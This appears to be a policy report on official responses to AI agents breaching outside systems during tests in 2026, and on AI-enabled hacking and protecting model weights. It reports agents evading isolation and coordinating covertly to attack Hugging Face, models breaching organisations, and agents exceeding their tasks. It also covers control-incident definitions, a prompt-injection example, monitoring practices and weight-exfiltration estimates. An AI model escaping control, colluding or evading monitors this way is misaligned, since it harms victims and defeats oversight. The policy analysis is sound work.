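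The Japan AI Safety Institute, founded in February 2024, publishes guides that companies can use to test their own systems. Its main evaluation guide covers ten topics, including toxic output, false information, fairness, privacy, security and misuse. A second guide explains how to plan and carry out red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and how to fix the weaknesses they find.

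These guides could help a Japanese business that builds a product on someone else's model and has never tested a model. They are less useful to OpenAI or Anthropic, which already run much harder tests. If a frontier developer refused to share its test results with the Japanese government, officials could ask again and publicly criticise it, but the AI law would not let them force it to comply.

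## What did authorities do when AI agents broke into real systems?

In 2026, agents from several leading developers got into other people's computer systems, mostly while the developers were training or testing the agents. Governments responded with inquiries, a hearing and voluntary guidance, and Britain began to amend a cybersecurity bill already in Parliament. Australia's government learned 84 days after the event that an OpenAI agent had got into its Medicare portal. None of the main reporting rules clearly obliged OpenAI to tell the government sooner.

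### Who noticed the break-ins

Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI's report says the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July. OpenAI had meant to keep about 1,200 agents isolated from one another. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* says that they found a way to use a shared message board and exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days without anyone noticing, and that about 700 of them carried out the attack.

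The attack prompted Anthropic to check its own agents, and it found comparable incidents. On 30 July it disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during evaluations going back to April. The models had been told they were in an offline simulation, but a misunderstanding with an evaluation partner had left the test machines connected to the live internet. This account comes from *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga.

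The same article says OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 cases between July and October in which agents took unauthorised actions during training or evaluation. About half affected an outside party. The article's author counts over 80 cases, but the disclosed ones are a safer basis for judging the problem. TechRadar includes Meta in the count but doesn't describe what Meta's agents did.

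| Case | Date | Who noticed | When the developer knew | When a government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents enter Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | July (European Commission) |
| OpenAI agent enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | Apparently OpenAI | August | 10 September (Australia) |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Anthropic | By 30 July | July (European Commission) |
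| Anthropic model sends a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | Unclear | About 28 September | Unclear |
| Google's Gemini breaches three companies | May | Unclear | Google confirmed it about four months later | Unclear |

In the Hugging Face case, the victim noticed the breach first, and the developer then took several days to recognise its own agents. The other cases took much longer to discover. There may be more that nobody has found, since Anthropic discovered its breaches only because someone else's incident prompted it to look.

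### The 84 days in Australia

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The timeline of the break-in looks like this:

| Date | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | An OpenAI agent gets into the Medicare portal | 0 |
| August | OpenAI becomes aware of it | 44 to 74 |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government | 84 |
| Late September | The public finds out | About 100 |
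| 6 October | Parliament holds a hearing | 110 |

Two different failures produced this delay. For at least 44 days, and possibly as many as 74, OpenAI did not know what its agent had done. It then took between 10 and 40 more days to tell the government. A reporting deadline that starts when the developer becomes aware could have shortened only the second period:

| Deadline after the developer becomes aware | Latest notice if OpenAI knew on 1 August | Latest notice if it knew on 31 August | Days saved |
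|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | 2 August | 1 September | 9 to 39 |
| 72 hours | 4 August | 3 September | 7 to 37 |
| 15 days | 16 August | 15 September | 0 to 25 |

California already required AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but getting into a portal probably would not have counted as one unless somebody was hurt or the model had deceived OpenAI to escape its controls. Any report would have gone to California's emergency office, which could have passed it to Australia but did not have to. New York and Illinois will require reports within 72 hours, but only from 2027, and their definitions would probably exclude the same kind of break-in.

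The European code gives developers two to 15 days, depending on the harm, to report a serious incident to the AI Office in Brussels. The EU AI Act defines serious incidents narrowly. If the agent had read patients' records, lawyers could have argued about whether this breached fundamental rights and whether the Act covers a developer's own tests at all.

Ordinary cybersecurity and data-breach rules mostly place the duty to report on the organisation whose systems or data were attacked. Australia's data-breach scheme broadly works this way, and so do Britain's current cyber rules, which give operators of essential services 72 hours to report after becoming aware of an incident, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill Progresses Through Parliament*. This makes sense when the intruder is a criminal, who won't file a report, but it works badly when the intruder belongs to a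 company that could easily contact the victim. A rule requiring the developer to tell the owner of the affected system within one to three days would have helped most.

Many organisations keep their logs for only 90 days, according to TechRadar, so a delay of a few weeks can leave investigators without evidence. If the Medicare portal had the same limit, its records from 18 June would have disappeared on 16 September, six days after OpenAI told the government. Other organisations with that limit would have been too late to check for similar visits in June if they first read the news in late September. After four months, as in Google's case, a company with 90-day logs would have had no records left to check.

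### Inquiries and subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is running an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so the break-ins did not prompt it, though they may have given the FTC more to ask about.

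The companies' documents could show when each developer knew about an incident and what it did next. But the FTC mainly enforces laws against unfair and deceptive business practices, so it would probably have a stronger case against a company that misled people about how well it controlled its agents than against one that was careless but honest. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential until it files a complaint or reaches a settlement, so the public may not hear anything for a long time.

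Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation of OpenAI in early September over the Hugging Face attack. Individual senators can also write to companies, as several have done this year about AI testing. Companies can legally ignore such letters but not a subpoena, which normally must come from a committee's chair or a majority of its members.

This is the main thing the November elections change. From January, Democrats will control the committees in both houses, and Hawley will need their support to compel OpenAI to do anything. The law firm WilmerHale expects the new majorities to use hearings, document requests and subpoenas to examine how developers test models before release and monitor them afterwards. It also expects questions about CAISI's independence and about whether staff and budget cuts have weakened CISA, the cybersecurity agency that receives many incident reports.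 The forecast is plausible, though the firm has an obvious interest in telling companies to prepare.

But the agent incidents will compete for committees' attention with the other likely subjects on WilmerHale's list, which include chip exports, military uses of AI, biased models and companies' donations to the White House ballroom. A committee that found serious failures could publish them and propose a law, but could not fine anyone.

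The Australian hearing had similar limits. It took place nearly four weeks after OpenAI notified the government, and it could put the company's delay on the record but could not impose a penalty. Making a foreign developer report the next case more quickly would require legislation. The European Commission has the strongest powers to follow up of the authorities asking questions, but it did not send OpenAI and Anthropic its more specific questions until November.

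### An incident has to be "uninstructed"

On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten practices for developers whose agents might get out of control during training or testing. The document gives two definitions, which the National Law Review sets out in detail. An "SI control incident" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence") has three parts:

1. One or more agents take significant actions.
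2. The actions are uninstructed.
3. They compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures, whether explicit or implicit, that define the task or let people oversee it.

The second definition covers near misses, which are events that did not lead to this but were about to, or foreseeably could have.

The word "implicit" means that a developer would not fall outside the definition just because it had never written a rule down. Before its July test, for example, AISI had not specifically told its agents to leave the rest of the internet alone.

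"Uninstructed" has a narrower meaning than it might seem. It means that neither the operator nor "any adversarial source" directed the action, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Suppose a company asks an agent to sort its invoices, and three different things happen:

- An attacker has hidden a line of text in an invoice telling the agent to email the company's customer list to a stranger. The agent does so. This is a prompt injection, in which somebody plants an instruction in material that the agent will read. The attacker gave the instruction, so the event falls outside the definition.
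- The invoices contain no hidden text. The agent can't open one of them, so it searches a colleague's files for a password and uses it to enter a supplier's computer. Nobody told it to do this, and it is a control incident.
- The agent finds the password and tries to use it, but a network filter blocks the connection. Depending on how serious the consequences could have been, this is probably a near miss.

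The distinction is useful because the causes need different remedies. After the planted instruction, the company should make its agent better at ignoring commands in documents. After the stolen password, the developer has to find out why the model went beyond its task and whether it would do so again. If officials counted the two kinds of event together, a sharp rise in prompt injections could hide a change in how often agents misbehave on their own. The agencies use the terms of cybersecurity law to describe the difference. A system is the target in an ordinary incident, while the AI system is the source in a control incident, though one event can be both.

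The difference matters little to the supplier or the customers in these examples. TechRadar calls the exclusion a blind spot, and it does create some practical problems. Investigators often can't know at the start whether a hidden instruction was involved. To find out, they need the full record of what the agent read, and the developer or the company using the agent may have the only copy. If a developer wrongly blamed an attacker, officials who count control incidents would never see the case. Prompt injections are still cybersecurity incidents, though, so the usual procedures and any legal duty to report them apply.

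The definition is harder to apply to the Hugging Face attack, because hundreds of agents exchanged messages before they acted and some may have been following suggestions from others. It covers actions by "one or more" agents, which suggests that investigators should look at the group as a whole. Otherwise an agent could count as instructed because another agent had told it to attack.

### Ten practices in five stages

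| Stage | Practices | Some of the steps |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls<br>2. Staff and organisation | Give agents only the access they need, list the network addresses they may reach, assess the risk before each run |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring<br>4. Protecting the monitors | Record what agents do and their reasoning, plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5. Evidence<br>6. Shutdown | Keep logs that agents can't alter, stop the affected run and pause similar agents |
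| Recover | 7. Checking containment before a restart | Rebuild from a clean copy, replay the incident to see whether the new controls would catch it |
| Report | 8. Affected parties<br>9. Government<br>10. The public | Share timelines and transcripts, send near misses to CAISI and the NSA |

The advice tells developers to design controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit mistakes, and to treat an agent's output as a possible attack on the software that monitors it. This is a reasonable starting point after this summer. The advice also tells developers to check the key facts of an incident with humans and with models from a different family, because a model might give a misleading account of what another model in its own family did.

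The guidance includes a step for a problem specific to AI, called "training-safe recovery". If an agent breaks out during training, a badly designed repair could reward the behaviour or teach the model to conceal it. Training-safe recovery avoids both, which takes more than restarting the servers.

The document would have helped in the Medicare case if OpenAI had followed it. Under Practice 8, developers should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, including those whose systems it only passed through on the way to its target. But the guidance is voluntary, and the practice sets no fixed deadline. Developers must still meet their existing legal duties. Beyond those, they can decide whether to send reports to CAISI and the NSA, and the White House Accord they signed in September does not change this.

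Lawyers may give the guidance more force than the agencies did. The National Law Review expects it to become the benchmark for whether a company designed and used its agents reasonably, and to appear in contracts and insurance questionnaires. That could well happen, because courts can consider recognised good practice in negligence cases. But a court would apply the guidance to a developer only after somebody had been harmed and sued.

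TechRadar mainly complains that the document is for laboratories, while their victims were companies and agencies that were not testing agents. The article recommends that such organisations give each of their own agents a separate identity and short-lived credentials, keep logs for longer, and make sure developers know whom to contact. This is sensible advice for a company that uses agents, but it would have helped Services Australia, the agency responsible for the Medicare portal, less because the agency first needed to recognise that a visitor was somebody else's agent.

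According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering a revision of its core incident-response guide, with one part on cyberattacks involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions.

### Britain changes its mind

Britain introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025, before any of these incidents. It updates the rules for essential services such as health, energy and water, and extends them to data centres, larger IT contractors and critical suppliers. Covered organisations would have to notify their regulator within 24 hours of an incident and send a full report within 72 hours. The bill, as introduced, covers incidents that could have done harm as well as those that did, which are the only ones covered by the current rules.

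In February 2026, MPs proposed adding AI to the bill's reporting rules. A minister asked them to withdraw the amendments, saying that the bill was "technology-agnostic" and that singling out AI would place "undue priority" on one source of risk (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). His view has some merit, because a hospital whose computers stop working needs help whether the cause was a criminal, an agent or a flood. But a general rule covers what happened to the hospital, and may never produce the information needed to stop an agent from doing the same thing elsewhere.

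The government's position had changed by 12 October, when Narayan (2026) told Parliament in *Artificial Intelligence Policy* that ministers were considering how the bill could protect essential services against loss-of-control risks and how organisations could identify and report near misses. The National Cyber Security Centre, AISI and the department responsible for the bill were also starting to plan how the government should respond when an agent causes serious harm. Narayan was more definite in a speech the same day, and *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that there would be amendments.

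The UK government tabled a clause on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says it should help officials understand how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. Much of what the clause requires in practice will therefore depend on that later legislation.

The House of Lords added AI agents to the bill, and MPs debated the amended bill in late November. According to Miller's *Cyber security*, the new clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked the minister for an example of what this would cover, and he said he might have to write to her.

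He could have pointed to the Hugging Face attack, at least as an example of losing control. The word "oversight" is harder to apply. Miller, who works for the security firm HelmGuard, argues that a company can't lose oversight it never had. A court might not read the words so literally, but a company that deployed an agent without monitoring should not be in a better legal position than one that tried to monitor it and failed. The secondary legislation could make this clear.

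The British clause also gives officials a power to gather information without imposing a duty to report, so they seem to need some other way of learning about an incident before they can ask about it. Miller says near misses will reach them voluntarily, "if at all". The words "capable of having" an adverse effect might cover a few near misses at organisations that already have to report, but probably not a case where a filter stopped an agent in time.

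Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, makes almost the opposite criticism, arguing that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. If she is right, this would be a large change for Britain, whose testing institute depends on developers' goodwill. Both criticisms could be right, since the clause might let officials investigate extensively once they start but do little to help them know when to start. An American developer could also refuse to cooperate, and Britain would then have to enforce its demand abroad or against the company's British business.

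Members of the Lords wanted the government to do more. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI. Lord Birt proposed a single Office for Cyber Resilience, because the bill covers only 12 sectors of national infrastructure and leaves out much of the economy. The government rejected a single regulator.

By 1 December the bill had not become law. The prime minister's office said the government would pass it, and promised another amendment committing ministers to review whether it should cover government services. Until ministers settle that question, a case like the Medicare one could happen in a British government benefits portal and the bill might not apply.

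### Reporting what nobody has noticed

Carla Baker, who handles British policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, thinks mandatory reporting will have little effect unless companies can see what their agents are doing in real time. She told Muncaster that companies have reported agent break-ins months after they happened, citing the Medicare case. The dates support her, because OpenAI took longer to discover that break-in than it then took to tell Australia, and a 24-hour deadline doesn't help when a company hasn't yet discovered the break-in.

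Detection is also difficult for technical reasons. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* summarises the findings of a NIST workshop in May, which more than 400 people took part in. The participants concluded that ordinary monitoring of networks, devices and user accounts may miss unauthorised actions by agents, because an agent may be using a valid account to do something that looks normal. Investigators may not be able to reproduce what an agent did, because the same model can behave differently when they run it again. Isolating one computer may not stop an agent, since it often has access to several connected services.

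Miller says that when his own company began monitoring its agents, it found them changing colleagues' code, skipping required reviews and installing unapproved software. One tried to fetch secrets from a live system. These actions came 50 to 100 steps into a task. HelmGuard, Palo Alto Networks and Mitiga all sell security, so they have a commercial reason to say that companies need more monitoring, but the summer's incidents give the claim some independent support.

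This is a good reason to require detection as well as reporting, but not a good reason to abandon reporting. In the Medicare case, requiring OpenAI to report within 72 hours would have saved at least a week, even if the company had detected nothing sooner. Reports also help other companies detect incidents. Anthropic searched its records because of the Hugging Face attack and found that its own models had been breaching organisations since April. An earlier warning about the Medicare portal might have prompted the same search in June or July, if OpenAI had known enough to give one. A victim that is told quickly can also check its own logs, which the agent's developer can't see and the agent may not be able to alter.

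A reporting duty can make detection worse if the deadline runs only from when a company learns of an incident, because the companies that monitor their agents least will have the fewest deadlines to meet. The October guidance already describes most of what a better rule would need, including monitoring of agents' actions, logs the agents can't change and regular tests of the monitors. Lawmakers could make those steps compulsory for tests of the most capable agents, and count the deadline from when a properly run monitor should have detected the incident, which would give developers a reason to look for incidents.

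## What is being done about AI-enabled hacking and the theft of models?

Governments have responded to AI-enabled hacking mainly by trying to repair software faster. In June 2026 the United States gave its civilian agencies three days to fix their most dangerous software flaws, and in July it opened a clearinghouse for flaws that AI finds. Britain has used frontier models to search its own systems for flaws. Governments have done less about the theft of model weights. The EU requires developers to protect their weights, but the US federal government mostly offers developers help. In December, press reports said neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could keep out skilled hackers working for a country like China.

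### Why defenders have less time

When a software company learns of a flaw, it writes a patch, which every organisation using the software has to install. Attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. They then write an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to break in, and look for organisations that haven't installed the patch. With AI, attackers can write an exploit within minutes of learning about a flaw, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). They can also use models to find flaws that the software company doesn't know about, and attack before any patch exists.

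Attackers can use an exploit from the day it is ready until an organisation installs the patch. The security firm Mandiant said in March that patches came an average of seven days after exploits. In 2025 organisations took a median of 43 days to fully fix flaws that attackers were known to be using, according to Verizon figures in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*. If those 43 days are counted from the patch's release, attackers have 50 days in total.

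An organisation that patched within three days would cut the 50 days to 10. Patching faster couldn't bring it below seven, because no patch would be available for the first week. The two figures behind the 50 days come from different data, so it is only an illustration.

Defenders can use the same models to look for flaws before attackers find them. But people still have to confirm most of the flaws and write the patches, and volunteers maintain much of the world's open-source software. In July, Luta Security, the firm run by Katie Moussouris, noted that only 97 (about 6%) of the nearly 1,600 valid flaws on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard had patches.

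Defenders can't rely on an attacker's model refusing to help. According to Mint, the security firm Irregular found that a model from the Chinese company Z.AI carried out complex attacks in simulations and repeatedly ignored safety instructions in separate tests.

### Three days to fix the worst flaws

Executive Order 14409, which also created the voluntary review of new models, gave the cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies. CISA (2026) issued one after eight days, on 10 June. Binding Operational Directive 26-04 tells agencies to ask four questions about each flaw:

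1. Can people reach the affected system from the public internet?
2. Is the flaw on CISA's list of those that attackers are known to have used?
3. Can an attacker automate the attack?
4. Would the attack give total control of the system, or only partial control?

The answers determine how quickly an agency must fix a flaw. A flaw that meets at least three of the criteria must be fixed within three days, according to Federal News Network's *AI directive focuses patching efforts on ‘highest risk’ vulnerabilities* (2026), whereas earlier federal deadlines averaged two to three weeks. CyberScoop and Mondaq's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* describe the three-day deadline only for flaws that meet all four. In those cases, the agency must also check whether anyone has already broken in, which is sensible because a patch does not remove an existing intruder.

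CISA analysed the flaws at one large agency and found that about 1% would need fixing within three days, while some 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. Postponing the less urgent fixes may help as much as the three-day deadline, since it frees staff to work on the urgent ones.

Tod Beardsley, who used to run the CISA section that keeps the list of known exploited flaws, expects three-day deadlines to be common. He doubts that more than a hundred agencies can meet them. Mondaq calls the deadlines "bordering on unrealistic" and notes that the guidance does not address flaws that have no patch or that attackers exploit before CISA lists them. AI is likely to make both kinds of flaw more common.

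Agencies have until 7 December 2026 to start meeting the deadlines, so it is too early to judge the results. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use, requires companies that sell those services to the government to adopt matching rules by the same date. CISA can only encourage other private companies to follow the directive, though they run most of the country's banks, hospitals and power grids.

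### Gold Eagle

The clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days after the order's deadline. It is meant to deal with duplicate and false reports of software flaws. If ten companies scan the same open-source program with similar models, the volunteers who maintain it may receive ten reports of one flaw and several of flaws that don't exist.

The Treasury manages Gold Eagle, with help from CISA and the Pentagon. Officials plan to use closed frontier models, including Mythos, to search for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Outsiders report flaws through a platform developed with Carnegie Mellon University. Software helps check the reports and remove duplicates, and then engineers from government and industry decide which flaws to fix first and work on the repairs.

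There is little public evidence of what Gold Eagle has achieved. At the launch, the White House (2026) said that it had already begun to take in and prioritise flaws, but gave no numbers. Gold (2026) reported in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* that officials also declined to name the companies involved. In August CISA released the software that sorts the reports, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. The government does not seem to have published how many flaws it has confirmed or helped to patch. Moussouris had urged it to measure the situation at the start, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

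Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that they had several doubts:

- Alex Stamos, the security chief at the firm Corridor, thinks the private sector was already doing the job well. IBM and Red Hat, the Linux Foundation and the security firm Chainguard have all started similar projects this year. Stamos would rather restore the staff and partnerships that CISA has lost under Trump.
- Moussouris said that the Carnegie Mellon team that handles the reports has too few analysts, so reports could wait weeks or months.
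- She also warned that a database of unpatched flaws is an obvious target for hackers, who could find in one place what they would otherwise have to steal from more than a thousand projects and companies.
- Several experts questioned the Treasury's role, because researchers and software companies have worked with CISA and the Carnegie Mellon team for years and barely know the Treasury.

The shortage of analysts seems the most serious of these, because if the clearinghouse sorts reports slowly, the backlog just moves there. Money may be part of the problem. The Congressional Research Service noted in July that the order relied on existing budgets and that the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse. Gold Eagle could still help where the government has better information than anyone else. For example, intelligence agencies may know which industries foreign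 hackers are targeting, which could help a water company decide what to patch first.

Gold Eagle also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which is about to expire. The law protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about threats and flaws with the government and each other. Without it, a company's lawyers might advise it not to share. According to The Record, a senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if the law were not renewed.

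The act has lapsed twice, in autumn 2025 and early in 2026. The latest extension, which Congress attached to a temporary budget, runs only until 11 December. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a longer renewal over concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035, but the Senate had not begun debating its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

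### Joint advice, and Britain's search of its own systems

Security agencies have also worked together on guidance. In May 2026 six national agencies issued guidance on AI agents. On 15 July American, British, Dutch and Japanese bodies published advice on disclosing software flaws, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. Neither document is binding, but shared advice saves companies that operate in several countries from having to reconcile different instructions from each agency.

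Britain has gone further and used frontier models to find flaws in its own systems. At internal hackathons run by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, staff used the models to find more than 400 flaws in public-sector systems, then patched them. Separately, in the October speech that Muncaster reported, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government's central monitoring service had helped to cut the time it takes to fix known weaknesses from 50 days to eight.

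Narayan credited the faster repairs to the monitoring service, not to frontier models. Repair time fell 84%, from 50 days to eight, which probably protects the public more than fixing the 400 flaws does, because it applies to every weakness the service finds. The number 400 is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the flaws were, how many systems staff searched, and how many of the flaws the older tools would have found. Staff did patch the flaws they found, whereas most of those on Anthropic's dashboard are not known to have been patched.

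Narayan announced that he and two other ministers would lead the "urgent use" of frontier models to find more weaknesses in government systems. He also promised a National Cyber Action Plan "soon".

### What banks have been told, and what they must do

Financial authorities reacted early to Claude Mythos Preview. The heads of the Treasury and the Federal Reserve briefed Wall Street's chief executives in the spring, and large banks were among the first companies to use the model. The Bank of England followed with a warning in November. These warnings do not require banks to act, though a bank's chief executive is unlikely to ignore one from the Federal Reserve.

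Most of the binding rules are older and apply whether or not an attacker uses AI. The largest banks in the euro area, which the European Central Bank supervises, have to follow an EU law on digital resilience that took effect in January 2025.

| Action | Kind | What a bank must do |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury and Federal Reserve briefing | Warning | Nothing |
| Bank of England's statement in November | Warning | Nothing |
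| Gold Eagle | Voluntary scheme | Nothing, unless it joins |
| US rule on computer incidents (2022) | Requirement | Tell its regulator about a serious incident within 36 hours of determining that one has occurred |
| British rules on operational resilience | Requirement | Keep important services within set limits on disruption |
| EU Digital Operational Resilience Act | Requirement | Manage technology risks and report major incidents; the most important banks must also let testers attack their live systems at least every three years |

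Supervisors could do a lot with these powers without a new law. The European tests are supposed to imitate real attackers, so testers could reasonably use frontier models if criminals do. But a three-year interval between tests looks much too long when AISI estimates that models' hacking abilities double in under five months.

The Gold Eagle clearinghouse exists to share the results of security scans among agencies. But the Treasury had promised American banks that it would keep their results private and away from regulators, according to American Banker's *The catch in Trump’s new bank cybersecurity hub*. A bank might fear that a flaw it reported voluntarily would come up in its next inspection. Avi Gesser, a lawyer who advises financial firms, said the biggest risk was sharing sensitive flaws "without knowing exactly who is going to get access to that data".

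Staying out may also be difficult for banks, because regulators might eventually expect them to take part, or at least to consider what the clearinghouse sends out, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse*. The government could remove much of this uncertainty by publishing a rule that says who may see a bank's reports and forbids supervisors to use them when imposing penalties.

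### The senators' letter

On 18 November two US senators, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Mike Rounds, wrote to Jay Clayton, chair of the White House's task force on super intelligence, that "our defences are not keeping pace". They asked for faster work on defensive AI tools and strong security standards for agents. Their best example was PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. AI found flaws in it, and government websites in Europe and elsewhere went offline in October after researchers disclosed critical ones.

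The senators also mentioned rogue AI disrupting banking services, which is harder to assess. In the week before their letter, technical failures halted American air travel and interfered with some services at JPMorgan Chase, but it is unclear whether the senators meant these events. On 17 November, the day before the letter, the country's top homeland security official said the outages came from ageing computers, not cyberattacks. By early December, Clayton did not appear to have answered the letter in public.

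The evidence mostly supports the senators. AI can produce an exploit in minutes, while Verizon found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on CISA's list in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The British figures suggest that a government can improve quickly when it centralises the work, but its own computers are the easiest for it to reach.

### Five levels of protection against theft

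Faster patching is of limited use if attackers can steal a frontier model and run it without safeguards. In 2024 RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale for how well a developer protects its weights. Each level is defined by the attacker it should be able to stop:

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
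| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal gang, or an insider | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading spy agency on an ordinary operation | 100 experts, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | The most capable spy agencies on a top-priority operation | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

Moving up a level gets much harder towards the top. A company can reach the lower levels with good ordinary security, such as prompt patching and strict control of accounts. At the upper levels, its defences must also withstand bribed employees, tampered hardware and flaws known only to the attacker.

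Model weights are large, which helps developers protect them from theft. A model with a trillion parameters stored at one byte each takes up a terabyte. At 100 megabytes a second, a thief could copy it in under three hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the computers that store the weights to one megabyte a second, copying takes more than 11 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit need not affect customers much because the model's answers are mostly text, which requires little data. However, it offers little protection against someone who physically removes a disk containing the weights.

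Insiders are a serious concern. In October police arrested an OpenAI engineer who had allegedly hidden an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. In January a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. As Mint describes them, neither case involved stolen weights, but both suggest that insiders will take considerable risks to get at a company's secrets. A company's own AI agents may also be an insider threat, since several got out of test environments this year.

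### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported in December that security assessments put both companies at level 3 or below, according to the Free Press Journal (2026). Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said they were "not even fully" at level 3 and well below the level they would need to defend against China. The report came after US officials disclosed that both companies had developed software that can break certain encryption standards, which would give foreign spies another reason to break in.

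In a risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that its security could not stop sophisticated insiders or government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. It said that it was investing in better protection and that no leading AI developer had reached the level required.

Anthropic's admission is good evidence that it falls short of level 4, because companies rarely exaggerate their own weaknesses. Its concern about insiders also fits Rosen's view that it has not fully reached level 3. Anthropic's claim that no other developer does better is less credible, because it has a reason to say so and can't inspect its rivals. The public evidence on OpenAI in these reports comes from Rosen and from assessments that outsiders can't check.

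### Who requires protection, and who offers help

| Government | What developers must do about weights | What the government offers or proposes |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Protect models with systemic risk and the equipment they run on | A code of practice with specific measures |
| California, New York and Illinois | Publish a plan that covers protection of unreleased weights, and follow it | Nothing comparable |
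| United States (federal) | No general duty | Help from defence, energy and intelligence agencies |
| United Kingdom | No specific duty | Advice |
| China | No known specific duty to protect weights from theft | A draft rule that would require licences to export some weights |

The European duty carries the strongest penalties, but both the Act and the state laws leave the level of security to the developer. A company could publish a plan that aims only to stop criminals, follow it, and break no law if a foreign government steals the model.

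On 5 June 2026, three days after the executive order, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It directs the defence and energy secretaries, the director of national intelligence and the head of the NSA to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could involve sharing information about threats, joint testing and research, or technical support. The memorandum does not require developers to accept this help or reach a particular level of security.

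Government help could still be valuable, because the NSA might know which of a private company's suppliers a foreign spy agency has infiltrated, and the company has no good way of finding that out itself. Rosen wants the government to give companies classified assessments of the threats they face and access to its security experts.

Federal law also punishes thieves, and the June order directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, according to the text published by the White House. Prosecution may deter an engineer in San Francisco, but it will do little against a foreign spy agency whose hackers never enter the United States.

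### Is a mandatory standard worth the delay?

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said that AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". The main argument against requiring more is that it would slow the companies down. According to Rosen, better security would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and limiting what employees can see. Researchers would find it harder to download tools, share results and run quick experiments.

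A developer that did this alone might fall behind its competitors, which is a good reason for a common rule. The rule would slow every American developer somewhat, so none of them would gain by neglecting security. Critics could say that the rule threatened America's lead because Chinese developers would not have to follow it, but a stolen model would threaten that lead too.

A rough calculation shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a developer is L months ahead and better security would cost it s months. Let p be the chance that a rival steals the model without the extra security and q the chance with it, and assume that a theft wipes out the whole lead. The expected lead is (1 − p)L without the extra security and (1 − q)(L − s) with it. Security therefore preserves more of the lead if:

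s < L × (p − q) / (1 − q)

With a lead of six months, which is within AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models lag, better security that cut the chance of theft from 40% to 10% would be worth a delay of up to two months. A cut from 10% to 5% would be worth about ten days. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can estimate these chances well, and perhaps nobody inside them can. But the formula covers only the lost lead. The stronger reason to protect a model is what thieves could do with one that hacks well and has no safeguards.

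The case for a mandatory standard therefore seems good, provided that it applies only to the most dangerous models and concentrates on protecting their weights. A developer could keep the weights on a few closely guarded systems while most of its staff worked normally. Requiring level 5 now would be unrealistic, since the leading companies may not have reached level 3. A law could require level 3 immediately and level 4 by a fixed date, with government help to get there. The standard would make little sense for open-weight models once their developers have published the weights.

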